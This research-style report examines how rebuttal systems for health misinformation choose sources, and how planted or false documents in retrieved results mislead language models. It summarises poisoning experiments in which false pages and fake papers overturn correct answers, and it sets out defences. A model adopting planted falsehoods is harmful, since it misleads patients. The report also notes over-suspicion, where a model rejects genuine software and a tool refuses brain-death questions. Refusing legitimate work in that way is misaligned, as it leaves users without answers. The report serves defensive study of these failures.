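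Masanneck and colleagues also credit the allowlist with halving the variation between repeated answers. The two figures in their text come from different models, so they don't establish this. Ratings varied for about a third of questions with Sonar searching the open web, and for 13% with Sonar-Pro limited to the two sites.

A more serious difficulty is that the questions came from AAN guidelines and the allowlist consisted of the AAN's own sites, which were likely to contain the answers. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader index, which suggests that the authority of the sources mattered more than the particular sites.

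Their figures also support a less favourable reading. OpenEvidence never cited a blog or a news site, yet it only matched the two stronger Perplexity models on the open web. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) put the questions to Prof. Valmed, a tool certified as a medical device in Europe that draws on a large curated database. In June 2025 it answered 76% of them correctly, 15% inaccurately and 7% wrongly, and it refused three questions on diagnosing brain death. That was significantly worse than Sonar-Reasoning-Pro with the allowlist and no better than Sonar-Pro with open search.

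These two specialist tools did not both beat open search comfortably, which suggests that removing poor sources is not enough. Directing the search to the right site was probably at least as important as excluding the wrong ones. The tools run on different underlying models, so the comparison is only an indication. Kirschner and colleagues also warn that the questions were public by then, so the model behind Prof. Valmed may have seen them in training, which would have raised its score.

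### How much a poor source matters

The second Düsseldorf study also examined whether the sources an answer cited were associated with its rating. One investigator labelled every cited page as professional (journals, official guidelines, medical societies) or non-professional (news sites, blogs, general health portals). Sonar's answers had lower odds of a higher rating when they cited at least one non-professional page (odds ratio 0.50) and higher odds when they cited an AAN page or journal (odds ratio 2.18).

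Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The two ratios would change those odds as follows:

- With a non-professional source: 1.5 × 0.50 = 0.75, which is a 43% chance of being correct
- With an AAN source: 1.5 × 2.18 = 3.27, which is a 77% chance

Halving the odds lowers the probability for this answer from 60% to 43%, not to 30%. The statistical model assumes the same odds ratio applies at both steps of the scale, from wrong to inaccurate and from inaccurate to correct.

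These ratios show only correlation. If no guideline passage clearly answers a question, a search will return more blogs and the question will also be harder for the model, even if the blogs do no harm. The comparison of open and restricted search avoids this problem because it used the same questions for both.

The pattern faded in the stronger models. For Sonar-Pro, only AAN citations made a significant difference (odds ratio 6.85). For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source did. The researchers suggest that weaker models gain most from not having to judge a mixture of good and bad pages. That is plausible, but it is also possible that nearly all of the stronger models' answers cited a guideline, leaving too few without one for a reliable comparison.

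Sonar-Reasoning-Pro still gained eight points from the allowlist. If poor pages did it little harm, most of that gain presumably came from retrieving more guideline text. That benefit would disappear for a rumour the listed sites had never covered.

### What an open search brings in

The case for an allowlist is strongest on subjects where people sell things. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study of stem cell treatments, which clinics in several countries sell for unproven uses. Researchers asked six chatbots questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" and "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?", and tested them in five cities. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, about nine per answer, and 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments.

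The share of links to for-profit providers varied widely by chatbot: 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Research institutions supplied 49.1% of all links, news media 11.9%, and government and other public institutions only 3.7%.

Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that has nothing to do with stem cells and that the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells purely for search engine optimisation, which means designing pages to rank highly in search results. Such a page can be a poor basis for a rebuttal even if it contains no outright lie, because a clinic has an incentive to describe a small early trial favourably and leave out the trials that failed.

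The problem predates chatbots. *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024), a post on a specialist stem cell blog, complains that Google's ordinary results have for years ranked unproven clinics as high as or higher than the US National Institutes of Health and universities. A model that relies on this ranking will give those clinics the same prominence.

The Simon Fraser figures count links, not bad answers, and a chatbot could link to a clinic while warning that its treatment is unproven. Claude and Grok answered these questions with few links to clinics, so choosing a different product might achieve much of what an allowlist would.

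That choice may not stay good for long, though. When Einarsson and colleagues tested their Icelandic service, it never cited RÚV, the country's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 answers from web search. In another run a few days apart, using the same model and nearly the same prompt, it cited RÚV 50 times. The main difference was that the second run required citations in a structured format, so developers may need to recheck a system's sources after even a small change.

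### Why another audit found 92% reliable

A much more reassuring figure comes from Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026), in *Counter with Evidence!*, whose system writes replies to hate speech. They took 100 pieces of evidence that their web search had retrieved and sorted them by source:

- 58% came from institutional or academic sites, such as WHO and PubMed
- 34% came from mainstream informational sites, such as Wikipedia
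- 6% came from sites in the style of social media, such as Reddit
- 2% came from sites that looked weak or unreliable

One study concluded that 92% of the evidence came from reliable sources. This figure and the one from the Simon Fraser study can both be right, because the two studies used very different queries about very different subjects.

Few businesses can profit from someone's search for crime or immigration statistics. But a parent searching for an autism treatment may be worth thousands of dollars to a clinic, so the clinic can afford to spend money on ranking higher in the results. In Nath and colleagues' system, a model also rewrites each hostile post as a search for facts. For example, a claim that Muslims commit most terrorist attacks becomes "global terrorism statistics by perpetrator group". But the Simon Fraser questions kept the hope of a cure in their wording, as a real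 user's question would.

The studies also judged sources differently. Nath and colleagues went by the type of site, which doesn't show whether a page was correct or relevant to the claim. They counted Wikipedia as a sound source, but the Icelandic reviewers repeatedly objected to it. Nath and colleagues partly credit the safe-search setting of their search engine, DuckDuckGo, but such settings mainly remove sexual content and wouldn't block a stem cell clinic's site. With only 100 items, the true share could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%.

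Even 92% is less comfortable than it sounds, because a reply usually draws on several pages. If each page has an 8% chance of being weak and a reply uses five, the chance that at least one is weak is:

1 − 0.92⁵ = 0.34

That is about a third of replies. The Icelandic results show the same effect in practice. Five social science students with a background in European affairs flagged about 10% of the sources cited from the web as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Because each answer cited nearly six sources on average, 35% of the answers they reviewed contained at least one flagged source. (By independent chance it would have been 46%, so the weak sources tended to occur together.)

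Readers also could not have identified these answers from the writing. Answers with flagged sources did not differ significantly from the others in fluency, staying on topic or answering the question. Most flags came from a single reviewer, and the reviewers' work overlapped too little to measure how often two would agree.

### Data voids

Some search queries return almost no reliable information. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines data voids as search terms whose relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Most are harmless because nobody searches for them. The paper explains that this changes when a news event or an unfamiliar phrase sends many people to the same term, and manipulators sometimes work quickly to fill the gap.

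A health rumour that introduces a new word can create its own void. Suppose a post claims that "jabsmog" from vaccinated children gives their classmates a fever. Health agencies have published a lot about vaccines and fever, but nothing that contains the word "jabsmog". A system that uses the post as its query will favour pages that contain it.

The reason lies in how keyword ranking weights rare words. In a simple version, a word's weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of pages divided by the number that contain the word. Take an invented index of one billion pages:

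- "Vaccine" appears on 10 million pages, so its weight is ln(100) = 4.6
- "Fever" appears on 5 million pages, so its weight is ln(200) = 5.3
- "Jabsmog" appears on 50 pages, so its weight is ln(20,000,000) = 16.8

An official page that matches "vaccine" and "fever" scores 9.9. A page that spreads the rumour also matches "jabsmog" and scores 26.7. Even a page containing only "jabsmog" would outscore the official one. Commercial search engines also consider a site's reputation, but that can only help if a reputable site has a relevant page.

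Ranking by meaning doesn't remove the problem, because a page that asserts the claim will usually be closer to the post than a page that explains, in general terms, what a vaccinated child can and can't pass on. Rewriting the query as "Can a vaccinated child make other children ill?" would help, because it uses words that health agencies use. But once a fact-checker has written about the rumour, the original wording becomes the better query, because the article will almost certainly quote it. A careful system would therefore search with both the original wording and the rewritten question.

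*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which searching for false news raised people's belief in it by about 20%, mainly among those whose search engines returned poor results. One test involved 3,006 people, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. In a statement quoted by Newsweek, Aslett suggests that data voids may be part of the cause. The effect also appeared months after the stories were published, so if data voids are to blame, some last for months. Language models start from the same results, though they might weigh them better or worse than these readers did.

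When no reliable page addresses a rumour, an allowlist can exclude the pages that spread it but can't supply a sound one. The search then returns nothing, or only general pages about vaccines, and the right reply is that the listed sites don't address the claim. The Icelandic study offers some encouragement. Its other mode, which searched only the service's own archive, often found nothing useful. In 87% of the evaluations that marked an answer from this mode as failing to address the question, the answer included a notice that the material was insufficient. The study tested recent Gemini models on questions about the EU, and they may behave differently when a health collection returns a passage that is nearly relevant.

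### What an allowlist leaves out

The neurology questions were all about subjects that the two listed sites covered, but real users ask about other subjects too. The two sites would be of little use for a claim about food poisoning, and an agency whose list contained only WHO and its own website would miss Africa Check's article on tiger nut drinks and cholera.

The Düsseldorf figures give a rough idea of how much coverage an allowlist needs. Let *c* be the share of claims that the listed sites cover, *a* the accuracy of restricted search on those claims, and *o* the accuracy of open search on all claims. If the restricted system declines to answer the rest, it gives more correct replies than open search only when:

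*c* × *a* > *o*, or *c* > *o* / *a*

For Sonar, that means the list must cover at least 77% of claims (0.60 / 0.78). For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the threshold is 91% (0.81 / 0.89), because the stronger model improved less. The calculation assumes that open search does equally well on claims the list doesn't cover, which is generous to open search when those claims fall in a data void. An agency might also accept lower coverage, since declining to answer does less harm than giving a wrong answer.

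Coverage can fall far below those levels. In Iceland, answers from web search addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, while answers from the service's archive did so in only 48.5%. This is an extreme case, because the archive had not been updated since 2013 and the questions were about a referendum in 2026. When the archive answers did address the question, reviewers found them about as accurate as those from the web (89% and 85%, a difference that could be due to chance). Reviewers considered 87% of these archive answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from web search.

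The gaps are wider in small languages. Only about 370,000 people speak Icelandic, and Einarsson and colleagues note that reliable material in the language is scarce or absent for many of their questions. They cite research that attributes chatbots' use of Kremlin-linked sites more to data voids than to large-scale poisoning of the web. A developer could put English sites on the trusted list and have the model translate them into Icelandic, but those sites won't discuss rumours that circulate only in Iceland.

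An authoritative site may also give guidance meant for another country. The Düsseldorf allowlist was American, and Kirschner and colleagues point out that American guidelines can differ from those that apply in Europe. A British parent who asks when a child should have a certain vaccine needs the British schedule, and a correct page from a US agency could mislead them. Masanneck and colleagues propose testing AAN questions with an allowlist of European guidelines, which would show how much of the gain remains when the list and the answer key come from different places.

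Restricted search also depends on how quickly the listed sites publish. If an agency takes three days to respond to a rumour, a live search limited to that agency will find nothing specific about it for three days. Adding news organisations and fact-checkers would shorten the delay, but these sites publish a wider mix of material and would make the list less strict.

An allowlist usually admits a whole domain, which can include both reliable and unreliable pages. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site that the public rates as fairly independent, also publishes opinion pieces by members of the public in a separate section. Whenever a reviewer flagged a Vísir page as untrustworthy, it was one of these pieces. Health sites have the same problem. A medical journal publishes small preliminary studies alongside guidelines, a university publishes enthusiastic press releases, and an agency may leave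 an old recommendation online next to the new one. Listing sections of a site instead of the whole domain would avoid some of these problems, but the list would take more work to maintain.

Somebody also has to decide which sites go on the list. Health on the Net, a long-running scheme that certified health websites, might once have supplied a list, but it closed in 2022, as *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) notes. Einarsson and colleagues are uneasy about a public body choosing the sites, because this concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains the list. They prefer to show readers where answers come from, have independent experts label sources, or let users choose which sites a query may search. With any of these approaches, a poor page could still reach the model unless the user excluded it.

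Masanneck and colleagues suggest a more flexible design, in which a small model picks a list of sites to suit the medical subject, the type of question and the user, and a second model searches only those sites. This could cover the missing topics and countries if someone has prepared lists for them. Einarsson and colleagues suggest that a model could vet each page against written criteria before the system uses it, though this would add a step to every query. Vetting pages would exclude opinion pieces on good sites and admit sound pages from unlisted ones.

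Another option is to search the trusted sites first and the whole web only if they have nothing relevant. The open search would then run mostly on new rumours and obscure claims, which have the fewest reliable pages about them, so the system would need its strictest checks at that step.

### The comparison that rebuttals still need

The Düsseldorf studies tested doctors' questions whose answers were in a known guideline, and the Icelandic study tested questions about the EU. None of them had a model rebut the same health rumour twice, once with open search and once with an enforced allowlist. Research on systems that write rebuttals from web evidence hasn't made this comparison either.

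Anik and colleagues' system still needs a test comparing the vetted collection with the open web, and an enforced allowlist could be another condition in that test. The claims should come from social media, not from the listed sites, and should include old myths, treatments that clinics sell, and rumours only a few days old in more than one language. Each search would run with both the post as written and a neutral query, because an allowlist may add little once the query is good.

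The researchers should count correct, wrong and declined replies separately, because a single accuracy score would hide the main trade-off. Repeating the test on the newest rumours after a day, a week and a month would show how long an allowlist leaves users without an answer, and how often the open web had a sound answer in the meantime.

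## What false documents do to an answer, and whether sound ones repair it

Every way of choosing sources lets some false pages through, so a rebuttal system has to cope with them. A 2025 experiment measured how well language models do this on health questions. It used questions and web pages from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), the research competition that also supplied the questions for Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' comparison of search engines and models. TREC's assessors had judged how correct, credible and useful the pages were for each question. The experiment counted a page as helpful if its answer agreed with medical consensus and as harmful if it contradicted it.

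The researchers kept only questions that had pages of both kinds. Of these, 22 were about COVID-19 treatments, with news articles from the first months of the pandemic, and 27 were about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, with pages from across the web. The researchers also used documents that a language model had generated to mislead. Some reworded existing harmful pages, some reversed the facts in sound pages, and some were new text that supported the wrong answer throughout.

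Six models answered each question without documents and then with one document at a time. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified whether each reply reached the right answer. A second classifier, GPT-4o mini, agreed with it closely (kappa of 0.82 on general health and 0.90 on COVID-19).

### One document at a time

The table shows the share of correct replies to neutral questions about general health, such as "Can Dupixent treat eczema?" The last column covers the generated documents that misled models most.

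| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Strongest falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

When given one harmful page from the ordinary web, every model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1 could answer 24 of the 27 questions from memory, so most of its errors were on questions it could have got right without the page. It did better with generated rewordings of the harmful pages, answering 61% to 63% of questions correctly, so generated text was not always more harmful than human-written text.

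The losses were smaller on COVID-19. Without documents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both scored 86.3%. GPT-4.1 fell to 70.3% with a harmful page and 19.2% with the strongest falsehood, while GPT-5 fell to 80.2% and 31.1%. The researchers suspect that developers trained their models to resist well-known pandemic rumours and focused less on claims such as duct tape curing warts. But the documents also differed, and a news article that gets a treatment wrong may do so more cautiously than a web page promoting a home remedy. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

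### How many harmful pages cancel the benefit

Suppose that a search returns a single page, which is harmful with probability *p* and otherwise helpful. GPT-4.1's expected accuracy on general health, in per cent, is then:

98.2 × (1 − *p*) + 37.7 × *p* = 98.2 − 60.5*p*

Retrieval lowers the model's score below the 88.9 it gets from memory when *p* exceeds 9.3 / 60.5, or about 15%. If all the bad pages were as misleading as the strongest falsehoods, the threshold would be about 10%.

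For GPT-5 the formula is 98.7 − 55.3*p*, and the limit is about 31%. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 from memory, so it had more to gain from a good page. With GPT-4.1's memory score, GPT-5's limit would have been about 18%, so the higher limit does not mean that GPT-5 was twice as good at resisting harmful pages.

Ordinary search results may come close to these limits. In Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' test, between 13% and 23% of the top results that gave a clear answer were wrong.

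The 15% figure is fragile because the memory score rests on 27 questions. One more correct answer from GPT-4.1 would have lowered the limit to 9%, and one fewer would have raised it to 21%. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) gives a steadier estimate because it tested six small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 920 yes-or-no health questions, also from TREC. On average, the models scored 82.4% without documents, 91.6% with a correct page and 42.5% with an incorrect one, which puts the limit at 9.2 / 49.1, or about 19%.

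Both calculations assume that the model reads one page. Most systems supply several, which can correct one another or repeat the same error.

### How the wording of the question matters

In the 2025 experiment, the researchers also asked each question in two leading forms, one leaning towards the right answer and the other towards the wrong one. For a treatment that works, such as Dupixent for eczema, the first form had the user say that a doctor had said the drug treats eczema, then ask for details of how it works. The second was "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?" For a treatment that doesn't work, the researchers swapped the forms, so the one citing a doctor leaned towards the wrong answer.

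Without documents, GPT-4.1 got 92.5% of general health questions right when the wording favoured the truth and 66.7% when it favoured the falsehood. With a helpful page, the scores rose to 97.4% and 93.0%, narrowing the gap from about 26 points to about four. With a harmful page, they fell to 50.9% and 32.6%.

People who have just read a rumour often ask about it in questions that assume it is true, so they have the most to gain from retrieval. By the same calculation as before, GPT-4.1 would answer such questions better with a retrieved page than without one as long as fewer than about 44% of pages were harmful. Rewording a leading question neutrally before the model answers should also help, since GPT-4.1 scored 88.9% on neutral questions.

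The researchers describe the effect of wording as the same across models and subjects, but their tables show exceptions. On COVID-19, GPT-4.1 scored 90.8% with either leading form when it had no documents. The two forms also differ in the source they cite as well as the assumption they carry, since one cites a doctor and the other hearsay. *When Helpfulness Backfires* describes a related weakness, that models go along with flawed medical requests even when they have the knowledge to identify the flaw.

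### Whether one sound page repairs the damage

The argument for combining guidance with live search holds only if sound documents limit the harm from false ones. The 2025 experiment tested this with GPT-4.1, first by pairing a helpful page with a misleading one.

In the hardest case, adding a helpful page recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. On general health questions with wording that favoured the truth, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% correctly without any documents, but only 1.7% when it had just the strongest falsehood. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when that page came first and 45.0% when it came second. With another kind of generated text, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 41.1% and 48.8%, respectively. On the COVID-19 questions, with that same kind of text, it rose from 54.9% to 68.3% and 76.7%.

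The order of the pages made little difference here, though placing the helpful page second worked slightly better. Han and colleagues found a larger effect in the opposite direction. Their models averaged 82.5% when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second, and reversing the order changed between 11% and 25% of a model's answers. The effect ranged from about two points for Qwen3.5-9B to 19 for Phi-4. Han and colleagues used smaller models and read only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", whereas GPT-4.1 wrote full replies. Developers deciding where to place official guidance in the prompt will have to test the model they plan to use.

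In Han and colleagues' test, giving the models the correct page alongside the false one brought their score back, at best, to 82.4%, the same as when they answered from memory.

### Whether a majority of sound passages is enough

The 2025 experiment also gave GPT-4.1 sets of ten passages. When eight were sound and two misleading, its accuracy recovered almost completely. It answered every general health question correctly when the wording was neutral or favoured the truth, whichever kind of misleading text was present. When the wording favoured the falsehood and the misleading passages reversed the facts, it still scored 96%.

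With eight misleading passages and two sound ones, the result depended on the kind of text. These scores are for wording that favoured the truth:

| Misleading text | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded harmful pages | not given | 88% to 94% |
| Sound pages with facts reversed | 26% | not given |
| Strongest falsehood | 4% | 25% |

When the wording favoured the falsehood, GPT-4.1 got none of the general health questions right against the strongest false text, even though two of the ten passages were sound.

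These percentages are rough because they appear to be based on about 23 general health questions and 16 on COVID-19. A system that gets one question in ten wrong would still answer all 23 correctly about 9% of the time. The researchers also placed the larger group first in each set and did not test an even split of ten passages, so we don't know how large a majority is needed.

In another test, the researchers pooled all the documents and had a standard ranking model choose ten passages. More than nine in ten of the chosen passages came from the generated false documents, and GPT-4.1 got 13.0% of the neutral general health questions right. This is close to a worst case, because generated documents already made up more than three-quarters of the collection, but it shows that ranking by relevance can increase the share of false material.

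A system that combines vetted guidance with web pages should control the proportion of each. If it pools them and keeps the most relevant passages, as Anik and colleagues' system does, it may end up with hardly any guidance. A developer could prevent this by reserving most of the places for vetted passages. But every sound passage in the experiment addressed the question, so there is no reason to expect the same effect from general guidance that doesn't cover a new rumour.

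### Tests of models from 2026

Larger tests with newer models confirm that a single false claim can overturn a correct answer. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the prompt included one false statement supporting a wrong option, and 51.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

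When the prompt contained a true statement for the right option and a false one for every wrong option, accuracy returned to 70.5%, but 18.7% of the originally correct answers still changed. The average recovered because the true statement also helped models with questions they had first got wrong, and those questions must have contributed roughly 13 points. A rebuttal system can therefore have good average accuracy and still spoil some answers that the model would have got right on its own.

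The models differed widely. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost 36.1% of its correct answers to a single false statement and only 4.2% when a true one was also present. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the original questions, lost 65.0% to a single false statement. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude a little but made the Gemini models more likely to follow the false statement.

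Clinicians reviewed 89 replies given after a false statement and found that 38.2% were wrong, relied on the falsehood and could cause serious harm. They also checked the questions separately and confirmed that the official answer was still correct in 84.3% of cases, so some of the changed answers may have been defensible.

False statements worked best when they sounded official. Statements presented as a guideline or clinical document overturned 69.5% of correct answers, compared with 18.5% for statements presented as a patient's belief. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* found much the same. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers gave models hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several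 models accepted it. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than social media posts did. (Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai gives nine models and over a million prompts, while HealthExec gives 20 models and more than 3.4 million.)

A rebuttal system may therefore be fairly unlikely to adopt false claims from the post it is answering, but much more likely to adopt them from a retrieved page that looks like a guideline.

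*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to real web search. It tested 13 models on search results in which one to three of every ten entries were false. The questions asked for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and a model failed if it recommended the product or service that the false pages promoted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never failed, while GPT-5.4 mini failed in 0.8% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. The average failure rate was 13.4%, far below the rate in *MedMisBench*, perhaps because genuine results always outnumbered the false ones.

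Three different false pages that agreed with each other misled Gemini 3 Flash in about three-quarters of cases, although seven genuine results remained. GPT-4.1, by contrast, got perfect scores with eight sound passages and two misleading ones. The tests used different models, but the difference in questions may matter more. Genuine pages about established products don't mention an invented one, so they don't contradict false claims about it. The same problem arises with new health rumours that genuine pages don't yet address.

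### False and retracted papers in vetted collections

DeVerna and colleagues recommend that platforms answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. This would exclude most planted web pages, but a collection of research papers can contain false documents too. Official guidance is less vulnerable to them because an agency usually weighs many studies before issuing a recommendation.

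In 2024, scientists posted made-up findings about "bixonimania", an invented eye condition they attributed to computer use. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* recounts that they also invented the authors and affiliations, and named the University of Fellowship of the Ring as a funder. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots still presented the condition as real. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers then cited the fake papers in an article for the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Until then, a collection limited to peer-reviewed papers could have included the article.

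A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, often because of error or fraud. The withdrawn text usually remains readable, and stored copies remain. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, for those retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 48% of the retracted papers in health and biology. For 79% of a checked sample of retracted papers in peS2o, the collection did not mention the retraction anywhere. peS2o is mainly used as training data, but a collection assembled for retrieval could easily have the same fault.

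A model's memory is little help in identifying retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models, without web access, about 161 prominent retracted articles. Each model wrongly classed between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. The models seldom made the opposite mistake, with 55 false alarms among 34,070 articles that had not been retracted.

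Looking up each paper in a database works much better. OpenAlex, a public index of research, correctly marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers checked in the study of training data. An agency could run this check whenever it updates its collection and remove any retracted papers it finds. The check can't catch a false paper that nobody has reported yet.

### Defences

Source weighting gives more influence to documents from reliable publishers. The software should identify the publisher from a checked record, such as the web domain or the agency's own catalogue, because official-sounding wording misleads the models. In Chen and colleagues' test, a single page made to look like an institution's misled the models in 14.2% of cases on average. Weighting sources by their style would have favoured that page.

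Requiring independent sources to agree can greatly reduce the risk of accepting a false claim. If each of three sources had a 15% chance of making the same false claim, and their errors were unrelated, the chance of all three making it would be 0.15³, or about 0.3%. If one person had written all three, the chance would still be 15%. Independence is hard to establish from the text. Chen and colleagues found that repeating one page several times hardly changed Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate, but the rate rose from 39% with one false page to 55% with two different ones and 77% with three. They recommend tracking where each claim came from and whether sources that cite one another share an origin. Requiring agreement can also exclude a sound correction to a new rumour, because the correction may at first have only one source.

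Checking documents against a model's memory means comparing them with the model's own answer, which it needs to give before reading them. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, altered reports of clinical trials to credit the benefits of real treatments to nonsense words, household objects or poisons. Without the reports, nine models sometimes treated the altered questions as implausible. With them, the models mostly accepted the results, and one reinterpreted a SIM card as some kind of flat material that the body might absorb. However, the prompt asked what the studies showed, so the task partly required summarising them. CLEAR, a system by Wang and colleagues, avoids this particular problem by keeping answers from memory and documents separate.

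A disagreement between the two answers still doesn't show which is wrong. The formula for conflicts between guidance and a web page also works with memory in place of guidance. If memory is right 88.9% of the time, as GPT-4.1's was on general health, and 15% of pages are harmful, the page would be wrong in only 59% of disagreements. If fewer than about 11% of pages were harmful, the page would be right more often than memory. A disagreement is therefore a better reason to search again than to reject the page.

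A second search can help a strong model considerably. On the hardest questions in *MedMisBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its correct answers when it was given a false statement. With a search tool and instructions to verify its sources, it lost only 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% with the same tool and instructions.

Warnings in the prompt are easy to add but less effective. Zhou and colleagues found that a warning about misleading context reduced the losses by 10 to 14 points. In Chen and colleagues' test, a similar prompt lowered Gemini 3 Flash's failures from 31.4% to 24.6%. In Mo and colleagues' study, sceptical instructions made the models only slightly more likely to answer "uncertain". Models can also be too suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every false page in the main search test, rejected genuine software as fake or unsafe in eight of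 ten additional cases that contained no false pages.

A system can also decline to answer when the evidence conflicts, but the model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should. When Han and colleagues supplied only an incorrect page and kept only the most confident answers, accuracy fell slightly. They did better with a detector trained to recognise confident but wrong answers. At the strictest setting, which answered about a quarter of the questions, the detector raised accuracy on those answers by 33 points over confidence alone. But they had trained a separate detector for each arrangement of documents, and in real use no one would know in advance which arrangement applied. The version meant to work across arrangements did worse than chance when the page was incorrect.

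## How quickly vetted guidance goes out of date

A vetted collection keeps out most planted pages, but its documents can become wrong as new trials appear, regulators withdraw drugs, and agencies change their advice. How much this matters depends on how quickly the subject changes and how often someone checks the collection.

### How long recommendations stay valid

Guidelines are based largely on systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a question. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for later evidence important enough to call for an update, such as a newly discovered harm or a change of at least 50% in the size of a main effect. Such evidence appeared within 5.5 years of publication for half of the reviews, and within two years for 23%.

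For 7% of the reviews, the new evidence already existed on the day of publication. Publishing delays explain part of this. Only 4% of reviews needed an update within a year of the researchers' last literature search, compared with 15% within a year of publication. To judge a document's age, an agency should therefore count from the date of its evidence.

Guidelines add their own delay. *The Utilization of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses in Stroke Guidelines* found that when a guideline came out, the newest review it cited was typically two years old and the oldest was eight. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* cites earlier findings that a fifth of recommendations go out of date within three years, and that more than three-quarters of the guidelines a US agency issued between 1990 and 1996 were outdated by 2001. The second figure is probably higher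 in part because a whole guideline can count as outdated when only a few of its recommendations are obsolete.

Advice on COVID-19 changed much faster than ordinary guidance. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the health service in England. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (2024), McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues at NICE tracked 1,182 of its recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, or about two years, and the median for drug treatments was only 335 days. An earlier analysis of ordinary NICE guidelines had found a median lifespan of 60 months, or five years.

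These lifespans don't show exactly when the advice became wrong. A recommendation's lifespan ended whenever NICE published an update, even if NICE had only fixed a link or had reviewed new evidence and kept the same wording. But a recommendation that new evidence had overturned still counted as current until NICE published the replacement.

### A simple model

Suppose that each item in a collection changes at random, at an average rate of *r* times per year, and that staff review everything every *T* years. The chance that an item has changed by time *t* after a review is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Averaged over the whole interval between reviews, the share of items out of date is:

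1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

With *r* at 0.1 changes a year and a yearly review, about 5% of the collection is out of date at any time. In an outbreak, *r* might be 6, meaning that advice changes every two months on average. A yearly review would leave 83% out of date, a monthly one 21% and a weekly one 6%. Both values of *r* are illustrative.

The studies above give rough measured rates to compare with the outbreak figure. If a fifth of recommendations expire in three years, *r* is about 0.074 per year. If half of systematic reviews need an update within 5.5 years, it is about 0.126 per year. NICE updated or withdrew its COVID-19 recommendations at a rate of 0.00155 per day, or 0.564 per year.

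| Kind of item | Rate *r* | Review every 5 years | Yearly | Monthly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline recommendations | 0.074 | 16% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Systematic reviews | 0.126 | 26% | 6% | under 1% | under 1% |
| NICE advice on COVID-19 | 0.564 | 67% | 24% | 2% | under 1% |
| Invented fast outbreak | 6 | 97% | 83% | 21% | 6% |

For most of medicine, a yearly check keeps a collection of vetted guidance fairly up to date, but the five-year cycle common among guideline groups is too long.

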